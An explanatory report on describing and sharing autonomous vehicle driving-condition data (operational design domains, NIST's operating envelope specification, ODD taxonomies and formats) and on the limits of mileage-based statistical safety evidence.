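# Sharing operational design domain and state-space data for autonomous vehicles, and its use in safety assessment

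## Why test results need a description of driving conditions

An automated vehicle drives itself only under conditions that its developer has chosen, such as certain roads, weather or hours of the day. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The conditions in which a vehicle is tested seldom match those of its everyday use. Developers, standards bodies, road authorities and regulators are working on ways to describe such conditions as measurable quantities and share the measurements, so that people outside the company can judge how well a test result applies under other conditions.

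Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International that the industry calls J3016. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. This excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, and driver assistance, which performs only part of the driving task.

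J3016 sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. For safety assessment, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but a human driver watches the road and supervises throughout. At Level 3, the ADS does all of the driving, while a person stays ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, nobody has to be ready to take over. If a component fails or the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, the ADS brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 ADS has no ODD limits.

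The manufacturer assigns the level to declare what it designed the system to do, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. The level is also a poor guide to how hard the driving is. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have qualified as Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task. An accurate description of a system needs both its level and its ODD.

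SAE International defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. All these conditions must hold at once, so the vehicle is outside its ODD after sunset even on the base's roads.

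A limit of this kind may reflect what the technology can do, but it may also reflect revenue or the company's appetite for risk, as J3016 notes in a footnote. Either way, the ODD is a design decision. The conditions that occur on the base (fog in January, a truck parked across the lane, roadworks at the gate) make up the base's operational domain, and they would occur regardless of what the vehicle was designed to handle. A developer may have good commercial reasons to keep its design decisions private, but those reasons don't obviously apply to measurements of conditions such as fog.

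Engineers choose variables to describe driving conditions in numbers. A state is the set of values those variables have at one moment. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) describes one car following another with three variables: the speed of each car and the gap between them. A scenario is a sequence of states over time, such as another car cutting in from the next lane. Testers can stage a scenario on a track or run it in simulation.

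Test results usually become evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standards literature describes the aim of such work as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI* that this is difficult on public roads because developers cannot foresee every situation the vehicle will meet, so some of the uncertainty remains however carefully they argue the case.

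Countries differ in who has to accept the argument. Under type approval, used in the European Union and Japan among others, a government authority certifies that a vehicle type meets the rules before the manufacturer may sell it. Under self-certification, used in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates and can order recalls afterwards. Some regulators also require developers to declare an ODD, which specifies where a vehicle may drive but not how well it will drive there.

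### What miles without a failure support

Participants at a 2019 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed two basic ways to assess safety, which Greer, Griffor and Wollman (2019) summarise in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicles*. A rule-based assessment defines safe driving precisely and checks the vehicle against that definition. A statistical assessment counts safety violations over millions of miles of real driving and extrapolates from their frequency.

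Suppose the vehicle fails with probability F on any given mile, where a failure may be a crash, an injury or a death, and suppose that what happens on one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of completing one mile without a failure is 1 − F, and the chance of completing n miles is (1 − F)^n. Now let a test fleet drive n miles without a failure. If F were large, that clean run would have been a remarkable piece of luck. So choose a confidence level C, say 95%, and discard every value of F that would have given the clean run a chance below 1 − C. The largest value left satisfies

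(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

which rearranges to

F = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

With confidence C, the failure rate per mile is at most this number. For C = 95%, this means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such fleets would have produced a record this clean. It does not mean that the vehicle has a 95% probability of being safe.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, brought this calculation into the debate on automated vehicles. The argument is older. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND study does not mention its two predecessors in aerospace, which came almost 25 years earlier.

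In the smallest possible test, a vehicle drives one mile without failure. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on its failure rate is then 1 − 0.1, or 0.9 failures per mile. If the failure is a death, Weng and colleagues calculate that this equals 90 million deaths per 100 million miles. No car fails that often, but one mile cannot rule it out, because a vehicle that failed on nine miles out of ten would still complete a single mile one time in ten.

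The case that made the RAND study well known runs in the other direction. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, set F to 0.0000000109 and solve for the distance:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles.

For rates this small, three divided by F is a close approximation. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance without a death. A single death along the way raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles, using the version of the formula that allows for failures. Showing that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. More common events need far less driving.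 Matching the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without one, and matching the rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without one.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their vehicles. The required distance has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, so the failure-free formula now requires about 272 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had analysed more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. The formula would apply to deaths on those miles only if there were none. Waymo also drove them with its service already open to the public, so the objection to requiring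 that distance before release still stands. Distance is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016, but a problem remains that more miles do not solve.

### The same answer at 3 a.m. and at 6 p.m.

The formula has two inputs, the distance and the confidence level. It has no term for traffic, light, weather or the kind of road.

Weng and colleagues illustrate this with two drives through Manhattan. In the first, a vehicle travels one mile from the Empire State Building to Times Square at 6 p.m. on a weekday, through cars, cyclists, pedestrians and a junction with traffic lights. Nothing goes wrong, and at 90% confidence the bound is 0.9 deaths per mile. The vehicle then drives the same route at 3 a.m. on empty streets, and the bound is again 0.9. An observer would learn more from the first trip, but the bound does not reflect that.

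Even if the failure rate varies from mile to mile, the formula's bound still holds for the average over the miles that the fleet actually drove, but that average may not apply to other miles.

Suppose that 1% of the 275 million clean miles ran through roadworks. Those 2.75 million miles support an upper bound of about 109 deaths per 100 million miles in roadworks, 100 times the bound for the whole record. If the fleet never met a condition, it has no clean miles in that condition, and the bound rises to one failure per mile, which rules out no failure rate. The total mileage alone doesn't show how much of the driving took place in each condition.

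Waymo's driving record is strong evidence for the conditions it covers, but those conditions are limited. Of the roughly 221 million driverless miles Waymo had logged by March 2026, about 90% came from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with 15.8 million from Austin and 5.4 million from Atlanta. Hardly any of those miles can have been driven in snow. Waymo compares its crash rates with human benchmarks for surface streets. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the vehicles also travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

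Sataua (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene. The good crash record and the regulators' phrase "imminent hazard", which the headline sets against each other, can both be true, because a low crash rate on city streets is very thin evidence of safety around freeway roadworks.

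The human benchmark of 1.09 deaths needs the same care, because it averages over every American road in all weather conditions and includes drunk drivers and motorcyclists. Kalra and Paddock chose it because they were considering vehicles that could drive anywhere a person can, and they noted that a more limited vehicle would need a different benchmark. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message in the same mailing-list exchange, warns that companies have an incentive to compare their own low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk driving. Koopman adds that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. This objection is harsher because it applies even to a perfectly matched comparison.

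There is unusually little dispute that comparisons need to match driving conditions. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a later RAND study requested by Uber's self-driving division, states that comparisons are likely to be biased unless their data come from the same ODD. When Waymo (2023) published results from its first million driverless miles, it asked that comparisons between automated systems account for road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends that authorities require developers to report incidents, along with how far and in what environments their vehicles drove.

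However, drawing data from the same ODD is probably not enough. Both Manhattan trips could fall within a single ODD that permits driving on dry city streets at any hour. An ODD lists the conditions in which a vehicle may drive, but not how often each occurs, so two fleets with identical ODDs can accumulate very different experience. If a fleet does most of its testing at night and then carries passengers through the evening rush, it stays inside its ODD throughout, but its test record makes its evening performance seem better understood than it is.

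Any claim about untested driving therefore needs to state which conditions the vehicle met in its tests and which it will meet in use. This requires a description of driving conditions exact enough for two parties to classify the same stretch of road in the same way, which is the purpose of the operating envelope specification that NIST has proposed. It also requires data on those conditions, both from the tests and from the places where the vehicle will drive. Finally, the claim needs a rule for inferring results in the conditions of use from results in the test conditions, and for quantifying the possible error in that inference.

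## What a description of the operational state space contains

The operating envelope specification (OES) is NIST's attempt to describe driving conditions in a way that two parties would apply identically. *Representing Knowledge about Cyber-Physical Systems and IoT* (Griffor, 2021) defined it for a conference audience in November 2021 as a "structured description of the operating environment for driving" that can support formal reasoning during testing, certification and driving. *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1* (Griffor, Wollman and Greer, 2021) set it out the following month.

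An operating envelope specification (OES) differs from an operational design domain (ODD) in that it is meant to support reasoning. An ODD can list "light rain" as a permitted condition, which tells a reader roughly what the developer meant but is too vague for calculating a stopping distance. An OES would give the friction between tyre and road as a number, so engineers could calculate the stopping distance at a given speed. NIST's *Operating Envelope Specification for Assessing Automated Vehicle Performance* (2022) quotes Griffor telling a transport symposium that "OES goes further" because it provides a framework for measuring the environment. Engineers can then specify behaviours such as following a lane or crossing a junction in relation to those measurements.

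An OES consists of whichever dimensions of the operational state space are sufficient for the reasoning at hand. Griffor allows these dimensions to come from the manufacturer, a set of test scenarios or a fresh analysis. For example, whether a car can stop behind the one ahead depends on the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the grip of the road. The width of the pavement is irrelevant there, but it may matter a good deal for a car turning across a crowded junction.

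NIST expects developers and safety assessors to use an OES to design tests. Vehicle owners could use it to check whether conditions suit automated driving. Remote operators would consult it while helping a vehicle, and the vehicle would need the data to respond safely to its surroundings. Griffor adds that states and cities could use it to plan roads or decide which automated vehicles to buy.

NIST had been working on the concept since early 2020. In its agenda for a workshop that July, NIST's *ADS Safety Measurement and Operational Design Domain* (2020) suggested four properties that such a specification might need: measurability, composability (descriptions of parts should combine into a description of the whole), comprehensiveness and reproducibility. Measurability and comprehensiveness are hard to achieve together, because the conditions that are easiest to forget also tend to be the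 hardest to measure.

### Reference, Nominal and Actual

Griffor divides the data into three layers. OES Reference is a catalogue of the conditions that can occur, such as junction angles, traffic controls, road markings, design speeds and sight distances. It holds no values for any particular place. OES Nominal fills in the catalogue for one place in its normal condition, with the physical dimensions of the road and the paths vehicles take along it. OES Actual holds live changes to the nominal values and an estimate of how long each will last.

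For example, the Reference layer would contain the entry "lane width, in metres". The Nominal layer might give 3.6 metres for a stretch of road. If a road crew narrows the lane with cones, the Actual layer would give 3.0 metres until 5 a.m. on Friday. A vehicle on that stretch, or an analyst reconstructing a test drive there, uses the actual value if there is one and the nominal value otherwise.

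Sending only the differences saves a great deal of data, since most of a road stays the same from one day to the next. But if the Actual layer contains no entry for a stretch of road, either nothing has changed or nobody has reported the change. If a crew forgets to report its roadworks, for example, the description still gives the nominal width of 3.6 metres, with no sign that it may be out of date. A usable description would therefore need a time stamp on every value, including unchanged ones.

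The layers also suit roads better than traffic. Unlike lane width, the gap to the car ahead has no single normal value, because its distribution shifts between 3 a.m. and 6 p.m. According to Griffor, NIST still had to gather statistics on changing conditions, such as weather and congestion, and merge them with the static map. The two Manhattan trips followed the same route, so these statistics are needed to tell them apart.

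### Design choices and measurements

Griffor's slides describe two spaces. The design state space, labelled "competitive", contains the conditions under which a system is designed to function, such as types of road, congestion and weather. The operating state space, labelled "non-competitive", contains measurements of all operating conditions, in a form suited to reasoning about how a system behaves.

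Suppose a robotaxi company has its cars pull over when rain exceeds 8 millimetres an hour. That threshold belongs to the design state space. A rival could infer from it how well the company's sensors work in rain, and perhaps which cities it will enter next. The rainfall record for Phoenix, in hours per year at each intensity, belongs to the operating state space. Every company in Phoenix drives through the same rain and could measure it with a gauge.

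The operational design domain and the operational state space can use the same variables. The company's design limits then mark out a region inside the larger space of conditions that occur. A regulator with the rainfall record needs only the company's rainfall limit of 8 millimetres to work out how many hours a year the cars would be off the road. The company would not have to reveal why it chose that limit.

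Road authorities have a practical interest in descriptions of the operating state space. A report by CEDR, the association of European road directors, describes authorities that cannot decide with confidence how to prepare their networks for automated vehicles. They have little public information and regularly overestimate or underestimate what the vehicles can do. NIST observes in a blog post that manufacturers do not typically share full test results for proprietary parts, so regulators cannot confirm the results or the methods. Publishing the operating state space would let manufacturers and regulators discuss those results using the same variables, though it would not reveal the results themselves.

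The slides don't justify the two labels, and the distinction between them is less clear in practice. If each manufacturer picks its own dimensions, its choice reveals something about its vehicles. For example, a company that records the sun's angle to the nearest half-degree probably has a camera that low sun can blind. A common Reference catalogue would mostly solve this problem, because every company would fill in the same list.

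The cost of collecting the data is a harder problem. Rainfall is easy to measure, but learning how pedestrians behave at a thousand junctions takes a fleet of cars with expensive sensors. The recordings may be among a company's most valuable assets, even though the behaviour they capture is not secret. Griffor's distinction identifies which information a company could share without exposing its design, but it does not address who should pay to collect that information.

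### What became of the proposal

NIST held a workshop on standards for automated vehicles in March 2022, three months after it published the OES. Griffor, the lead author of the OES, moderated the safety panel, whose members came from SAE International and companies including Aurora, Intel and Zoox. The panel wanted baseline expectations of safety for conditions such as poor road surfaces, pedestrians and emergency vehicles, but found no standard vocabulary for discussing these variables (Schlenoff, Lightman and colleagues, *Workshop Report*, 2022). With Griffor as moderator, the panel almost certainly knew about the OES, so its finding suggests that the industry had not adopted the OES as a common language.

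A second workshop in September 2023 drew more than 600 people, over 40% of them from industry. Participants again asked for a common language and also for open data sets (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024, *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles*). The sessions covered six topics, including perception, cybersecurity and the digital infrastructure that would carry live road data to vehicles.

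*Feature Description for Assessing Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Griffor, Hajjaj and colleagues, 2024) includes the OES in a larger template that describes a driving feature by its level of automation, ODD, OES and behaviour specification. The behaviour specification states in measurable terms what the feature should do on the road. Testers can fill in NIST's public spreadsheet of the same title (2024) for their own features.

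Specifying behaviour separately clarifies whether the OES includes performance criteria. In its blog post, NIST had compared the ODD to a vehicle's résumé and the OES to a job description, and had written that the OES includes criteria for assessing the car's performance. Griffor's 2021 definition covers only the environment. This narrower definition is more useful for sharing data, because two parties can agree on how much rain fell even if they disagree about how a car should drive in it.

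The worked example in NIST (2024) is automatic emergency braking, a sensible place to start because braking for an obstacle involves few dimensions. But emergency braking is not an ADS, so the example is weak evidence that the method would work for a car that does all the driving.

There is little sign that any regulator or manufacturer has adopted the OES under that name, but similar ideas have appeared under other names. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes that developers define a "target operating domain" for the place of deployment alongside the ODD, because conditions there may differ from those the vehicle was designed for. The standards association ASAM has published a data format, OpenODD, that covers both the target and current operational domains, which are close to NIST's Nominal and Actual layers. NIST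 has also paid for an online tool, built by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which it presents as a way to quantify driving conditions in a city and compare them with those in another.

### What each dimension has to state

For a calculation to run on the description, each dimension needs a variable with an exact definition, a unit, a range and a resolution. The description must also state whether the value is static or changing, whether anyone can observe it, and how often it is expected to occur. Existing documents supply some of this information. The industry consortium AVSC provides labels, definitions and measurement ranges for some conditions, and the international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* includes both static and dynamic attributes.

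The rows below are example entries. The first three are the dimensions Weng and colleagues use for one car following another, with ranges from one of their traffic simulations. The resolutions and the last two rows are illustrative.

| Variable | Unit | Range | Resolution | Static or changing | Observable from the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own speed | m/s | 0 to 30 | 1 | Changing | Yes |
| Speed of the car ahead | m/s | 0 to 30 | 1 | Changing | Yes, by radar |
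| Gap, bumper to bumper | m | 0 to 100 | 5 | Changing | Yes, by radar or laser |
| Gradient of the road | % | −10 to 10 | 1 | Static | Yes, from a map |
| Friction of the road surface | none | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 | Changing | Only roughly, until the car brakes |

The range limits what a result can cover. Weng and colleagues set a different range for each data source. For recordings of German motorways, they used speeds between 20 and 35 metres per second and gaps of up to 50 metres. Traffic jams fall outside that range, so a result from those recordings does not apply to them, even on the same road.

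Resolution determines which situations count as the same. With the steps in the table, the first three dimensions divide into 30 × 30 × 20 = 18,000 cells. Gaps of 1 metre and 4 metres fall in the same cell. Both are too short at motorway speed, but only the 4-metre gap is comfortable in a queue moving at walking pace. A finer grid would separate the two gaps but would need more data to fill.

A description that calls a dimension "observable" has to specify the observer. A car estimates the gap to the vehicle ahead with its own sensors, and the estimate may be wrong. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) recounts how a robotaxi following a long articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. The gap was an obvious dimension to include, but the robotaxi was using the wrong value for it. If a company fills in its description from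 the car's own log, the description will contain the same mistake. An assessor therefore needs to know whether each value comes from the car under test or from an independent measurement, such as a roadside camera.

Expected frequency is a distribution over combinations of values, so it does not fit into a table cell, and separate frequencies for each dimension are not enough. Suppose a car spends 1% of its time in roadworks and 10% of its time driving at night. If the two are independent, it spends 0.1% of its time in roadworks at night. If the road authority schedules all roadworks at night to avoid traffic, the figure is 1%, even though the two separate percentages are the same.

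### From three dimensions to seventeen

Three dimensions describe a car following one other car in a single lane. To describe the surrounding traffic, Weng and colleagues divide the area around the car into six regions: front left, front centre, front right, and the same three behind. They record the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle in each region. Six vehicles with two values each, plus the car's own speed, make 13 dimensions.

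Pedestrians add four more dimensions. Weng and colleagues consider only people in front of the car, and pick the one nearest to its front left corner and the one nearest to its front right corner. For each person, they record the distance ahead and the distance to the side. The combined space has 1 + 12 + 4 = 17 dimensions.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every dimension has only ten steps, three dimensions give 1,000 cells, 13 give 10 trillion, and 17 give 100,000 trillion. A car that entered ten new cells every second would take about 32,000 years to visit every cell of the 13-dimensional space. Real traffic keeps to a small part of the space, so the task is smaller than this figure suggests, but nobody can complete such a description by driving through every cell.

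Even a state with 17 dimensions simplifies traffic heavily. If the region straight ahead is empty, Weng and colleagues enter an imaginary car there, at the maximum distance and the same speed as their own, so an empty road has the same state as a road with a real car at that distance and speed. This probably does no harm, because the risk is about the same in both cases. When a vehicle is alongside, they set its distance to zero however far the two overlap. They leave out its sideways position within its lane, reasoning that the lane's width already limits it. A lorry drifting towards the lane marking therefore has the same state as one that keeps to the middle.

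Whatever the state leaves out goes into a second term. Weng and colleagues write the motion of the traffic as

s(t + 1) = f(s(t); ω(t)),

where s(t) is the state at time t, f is the rule by which it changes, and ω(t) stands for disturbances that nobody has recorded. In the car-following case, ω contains the gradient and curvature of the road, the weather and the friction of the surface. Two cars can start from the same s and end up in different places because ω differed. Anyone can move a variable from ω into s, and Weng and colleagues suggest road curvature, weather and even the intentions of other drivers as candidates, but only with a simulator or a sensor that can supply its value.

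### Toll booths, police stops and parking chairs

Most engineers would think of the dimensions so far. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Koopman and Fratrik, two safety engineers with experience of many automated vehicle projects, list dimensions that developers tend to miss. Earlier guidance from NHTSA had named road types, geography, speed and weather, followed by "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik found that this "other" category was long, and hard to fill in without a lot of experience.

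Some of their entries are physical features that change over a short distance. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, a post by Koopman and Fratrik (2019) that accompanies the list, gives the example of Canton Avenue, which is less than four miles from the centre of Pittsburgh and unofficially the steepest street in the world. Its upper half is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. A developer who defined an ODD by drawing a circle around the city centre could easily include the street by accident.

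Toll booths and police traffic stops are on the list as rare conditions that a vehicle still has to handle. A toll booth is static and appears on a map, so the number of times a fleet will meet one can be calculated from its routes. A police stop can happen anywhere and lasts a few minutes, so its frequency has to come from records. It should be included even if it is rare, because a large fleet may still meet it often. If a car met a police stop once in 100,000 miles, a fleet that drove a million miles a week would meet ten a week.

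Local customs are the most awkward entries because they have no unit of measurement. Koopman and Fratrik mention social norms, the signals drivers use to negotiate with each other, and the chairs residents use to reserve street parking. They also list signs that differ from region to region, such as blue stop signs, and temporary rules, such as those for a hurricane evacuation. An engineer can sometimes find a number to stand in for a custom, such as the share of drivers in a city who stop for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. That number would fit well in a Nominal layer, but it omits how the driver and the pedestrian come to an understanding.

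Koopman and Fratrik also count the "availability and freshness" of map information as part of the environment, which addresses the problem of the unreported roadworks.

Koopman and Fratrik's list of operating conditions is only one of four axes. The others are the objects and events that a vehicle must detect, the manoeuvres it performs, and the faults it must manage. In general, developers have to consider every combination across all four, and either handle it or declare it out of bounds. Koopman and Fratrik conclude that even their long list "is almost certainly incomplete".

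### The open-world objection

Koopman and Widen turn that admission into an argument of principle against a set of safety standards that judge whether a vehicle is safe within a specified environment. They do not discuss the OES, but their argument applies to any description that someone has to write in advance, and it is the most serious objection to the whole approach.

Public roads are an open world, in which new kinds of objects and events keep appearing. Koopman and Widen list robotaxis that dragged downed power lines and emergency barrier tape along a street, and one that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A committee choosing the dimensions of the state space before that incident would probably not have included whether concrete was wet or set.

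The difficulty is greatest if hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that much of the risk comes from a large number of hazards that are each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 different hazards, and a car meets each one on average once in 100 million miles. It will then meet some hazard about every 10,000 miles. After 10 million miles, a fleet will have had about 1,000 encounters, involving roughly 950 different hazards. Even if its engineers have added all 950 to the description and fixed the car's response to each, more than 9,000 remain, and the fleet will still meet an unlisted hazard about every 11,000 miles.

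Koopman and Widen also point out that a machine learning system has great difficulty recognising when it has met a safety-relevant dimension that was missing from its training data. If the training images contain too few people in yellow clothes, the system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or even that a person is there. It may classify yellow emergency tape, which is meant to keep vehicles out, as a harmless strip of plastic.

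A missing dimension causes trouble for the analyst too, because it makes two different situations look like one state. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary car 40 metres ahead. In the three-dimensional space, the state is (20, 0, 40). If the car brakes at once and as hard as the road allows, its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. On a dry road with μ = 0.8, the car needs about 25 metres and stops with room to spare. On a slippery wet road with μ = 0.4 it needs 51 metres, and it hits the stationary car at about 9 metres per second. The description has one entry for both events.

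Suppose the road was wet in 5% of the tests that passed through this state, so the record shows a crash rate of 5%. The company then moves to a city where the road is wet 30% of the time. Its cars enter the same state and crash six times as often, which no one could have predicted from the three-number description. This is the same error as in the two Manhattan trips, on a smaller scale.

Counting crashes per mile has the advantage of not requiring a list of conditions, so a crash in wet concrete adds to the total even if nobody anticipated wet concrete. An incomplete list becomes a problem when someone uses it to apply results from one place to another.

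### Replies to the objection

Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, acknowledges that none of the published lists of conditions is guaranteed to be complete. To limit the effect of gaps, developers can start with a coarse description that covers the whole environment, then refine each element to see whether more detail affects the vehicle. Experience on the road shows where detail matters, for example when a sensor turns out to be sensitive to a certain kind of light. Hawkins also finds it reassuring that the published lists overlap so much. The overlap is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because several of the lists' compilers drew on reviews of the existing literature and may have inherited its gaps.

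Another reply is to narrow the ODD. Koopman and Fratrik note that many vehicles will not have to deal with everything on their list if their ODD is narrow enough. A shuttle on a fenced campus, for example, will not encounter toll booths. A narrow ODD helps only while the vehicle stays inside it, and Koopman and Widen point out that conditions can change without warning and put it outside, as when heavy rain falls on a day forecast to be sunny. They want safety to include how the vehicle responds when this happens, and their proposed definition of a safety case deliberately omits the usual restriction to a given environment.

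That demand seems right, but the description is still needed. A car has to detect that it has left its ODD before it can respond. For rain or darkness, it can compare a measurement with a limit. Detection is hard when the description omits a dimension that nobody measures.

The safety standards rely on feedback after release to deal with those. Koopman and Widen compare two of these standards. ISO 21448, an international standard, has developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce them step by step, but it is based on the assumption that they will have found enough before the first release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, allows for the possibility that substantial uncertainty may remain at that point, and requires developers to track safety indicators in the field and keep correcting the system as new hazards emerge.

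A state-space description can help with this kind of correction. If friction is missing from the car-following example, the decelerations recorded when cars brake as hard as they can from the state (20, 0, 40) will form two groups, one near 8 metres per second squared on dry roads and the other near 4 on wet ones. An analyst who sees two groups in one cell knows that a dimension is missing before knowing which one. The method needs many visits to the same cell, so it works for common conditions such as wet roads but not for rare ones such as wet concrete.

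Weng and colleagues give a more formal answer, without trying to list everything in ω. Their result holds even if the disturbances are not measured, provided that the test data follow the same distribution as the driving environment in question. In the example above, a crash rate of 5% is correct for any city where the road is wet 5% of the time in that state. This condition is hard to meet, and nobody can check it for unrecorded disturbances. A description should at least name the known variables that it leaves in ω, so that a user in a rainier city can see that friction is one of them.

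None of this removes the heavy tail, but companies can avoid each having to discover all of it separately. Koopman and Fratrik offered their list as the start of a public master list, and hoped the industry would share such information so that known problems would no longer cause avoidable losses. In NIST's terms, each discovery would become a new entry in the Reference layer. An entry for wet concrete might reveal that one of a company's cars got stuck in it, but it would not reveal how the cars detect it, so it would count as non-competitive under Griffor's distinction.

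## How an operational design domain is written so that others can check it

AVSC (2020) points out that an outsider cannot determine a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it, because the limits are partly business decisions. A test can show that a car can drive in light rain, but not that its developer meant it to. The developer therefore has to declare the ODD, and a road authority has to be able to compare the declaration with the conditions on its roads. This requires an agreed list of conditions, called a taxonomy, and rules for stating which of them the ODD includes.

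### An agreed list of conditions

Khastgir (2020) wrote *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* for the British Standards Institution, which issued it as PAS 1883. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), builds on this taxonomy and keeps its three top-level groups.

Scenery covers whatever is fixed in place, such as roads, junctions and tunnels. A swing bridge counts as scenery because it opens and closes without changing its location. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements cover the traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

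Each group branches into finer attributes, and an ODD that includes an attribute includes everything beneath it. An ODD that includes "rainfall", for example, includes cloudbursts. If the car can handle only light rain, the developer has to be more specific and write "below 2.5 millimetres an hour". ISO applies the same rule to places, so a zone drawn as a circle around the centre of Pittsburgh would include the steep Canton Avenue unless the developer explicitly excluded it.

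Both standards call their lists ODD taxonomies. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects to the name because an ODD belongs to one vehicle and changes whenever its engineers change the sensors, while the list of attributes describes the surroundings of any vehicle. This distinction is similar to NIST's distinction between design choices and measurements.

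### Rain in four documents

Khastgir measures rain in millimetres per hour and suggests five bands: light (below 2.5), moderate (2.5 to 7.6), heavy (7.6 to 50), violent (50 to 100) and cloudburst (above 100). Anyone who states an intensity must also give the period and area over which they averaged it, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres.

Whether a car is inside its ODD can depend on the period over which rainfall is averaged. Suppose rain falls at 30 millimetres an hour for one minute, and the next nine minutes are dry. A gauge that averages over one minute records heavy rain, while one that averages over all ten records 3 millimetres an hour, which is moderate. A car limited to moderate rain has left its ODD by the first reading but not by the second, although its cameras are exposed to the same rain whichever gauge is used.

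ISO also uses 2.5 millimetres an hour as its example of a limit for light rain, and lets a developer add a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Adding a duration makes the limit more realistic but harder to check, because a single rainfall reading is no longer enough to tell whether the car is inside its operational design domain.

AVSC wrote its lexicon for the public as well as for engineers. The lexicon draws on existing references for weather terms, including the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry for rain. AVSC's method starts with the road network, then describes the fixed routes and their infrastructure, then the constraints on operating there, and ends with a written narrative. The narrative suits a passenger who wants to know whether the taxi will come in a storm, but somebody has to translate it before a computer can use it.

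The French transport ministry bases its ODD descriptors on what the vehicle can perceive. *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (DGITM, 2022) lists rain, fog and brightness together as conditions that change visibility. Every descriptor must be measurable and observable by the system or by outside equipment it relies on. The ministry wants to match a vehicle's descriptors with those of a particular route, so that an operator can show that the vehicle fits the route.

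DGITM also excludes hazards and the vehicle's responses to them from the ODD. If the ODD listed the pedestrian movements that a car can handle, a driver would have to know the list to predict when the car might hand back control. Listing the hazards a system can recognise would also reveal the limits of its detection, which are probably a company's most commercially sensitive data.

A limit on visibility has no exact equivalent in millimetres of rain per hour, because the effect of rain on a sensor depends on the size of the drops as well as the amount of water. A regulator who receives one declaration of each kind cannot rank them without further measurements.

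### Files that a computer can read

ASAM's OpenODD is the main attempt at a common file format for ODDs. ASAM released the current version, 1.0.0, in April 2025, and it is free to download. Developers can write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values), in a spreadsheet, or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and the format supports translation between the three. The University of Warwick, which led the work on the concept, said OpenODD is meant to let authorities find out whether a vehicle may drive in their area.

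OpenODD users supply their own taxonomy, then write modules that specify which of its conditions the ODD includes or excludes. ASAM's earlier concept paper explains that no taxonomy will list everything on a road, but an ODD can still be complete with respect to its chosen taxonomy. Such an ODD places every attribute in the taxonomy either inside or outside a sharp boundary, and a computer can verify that it does.

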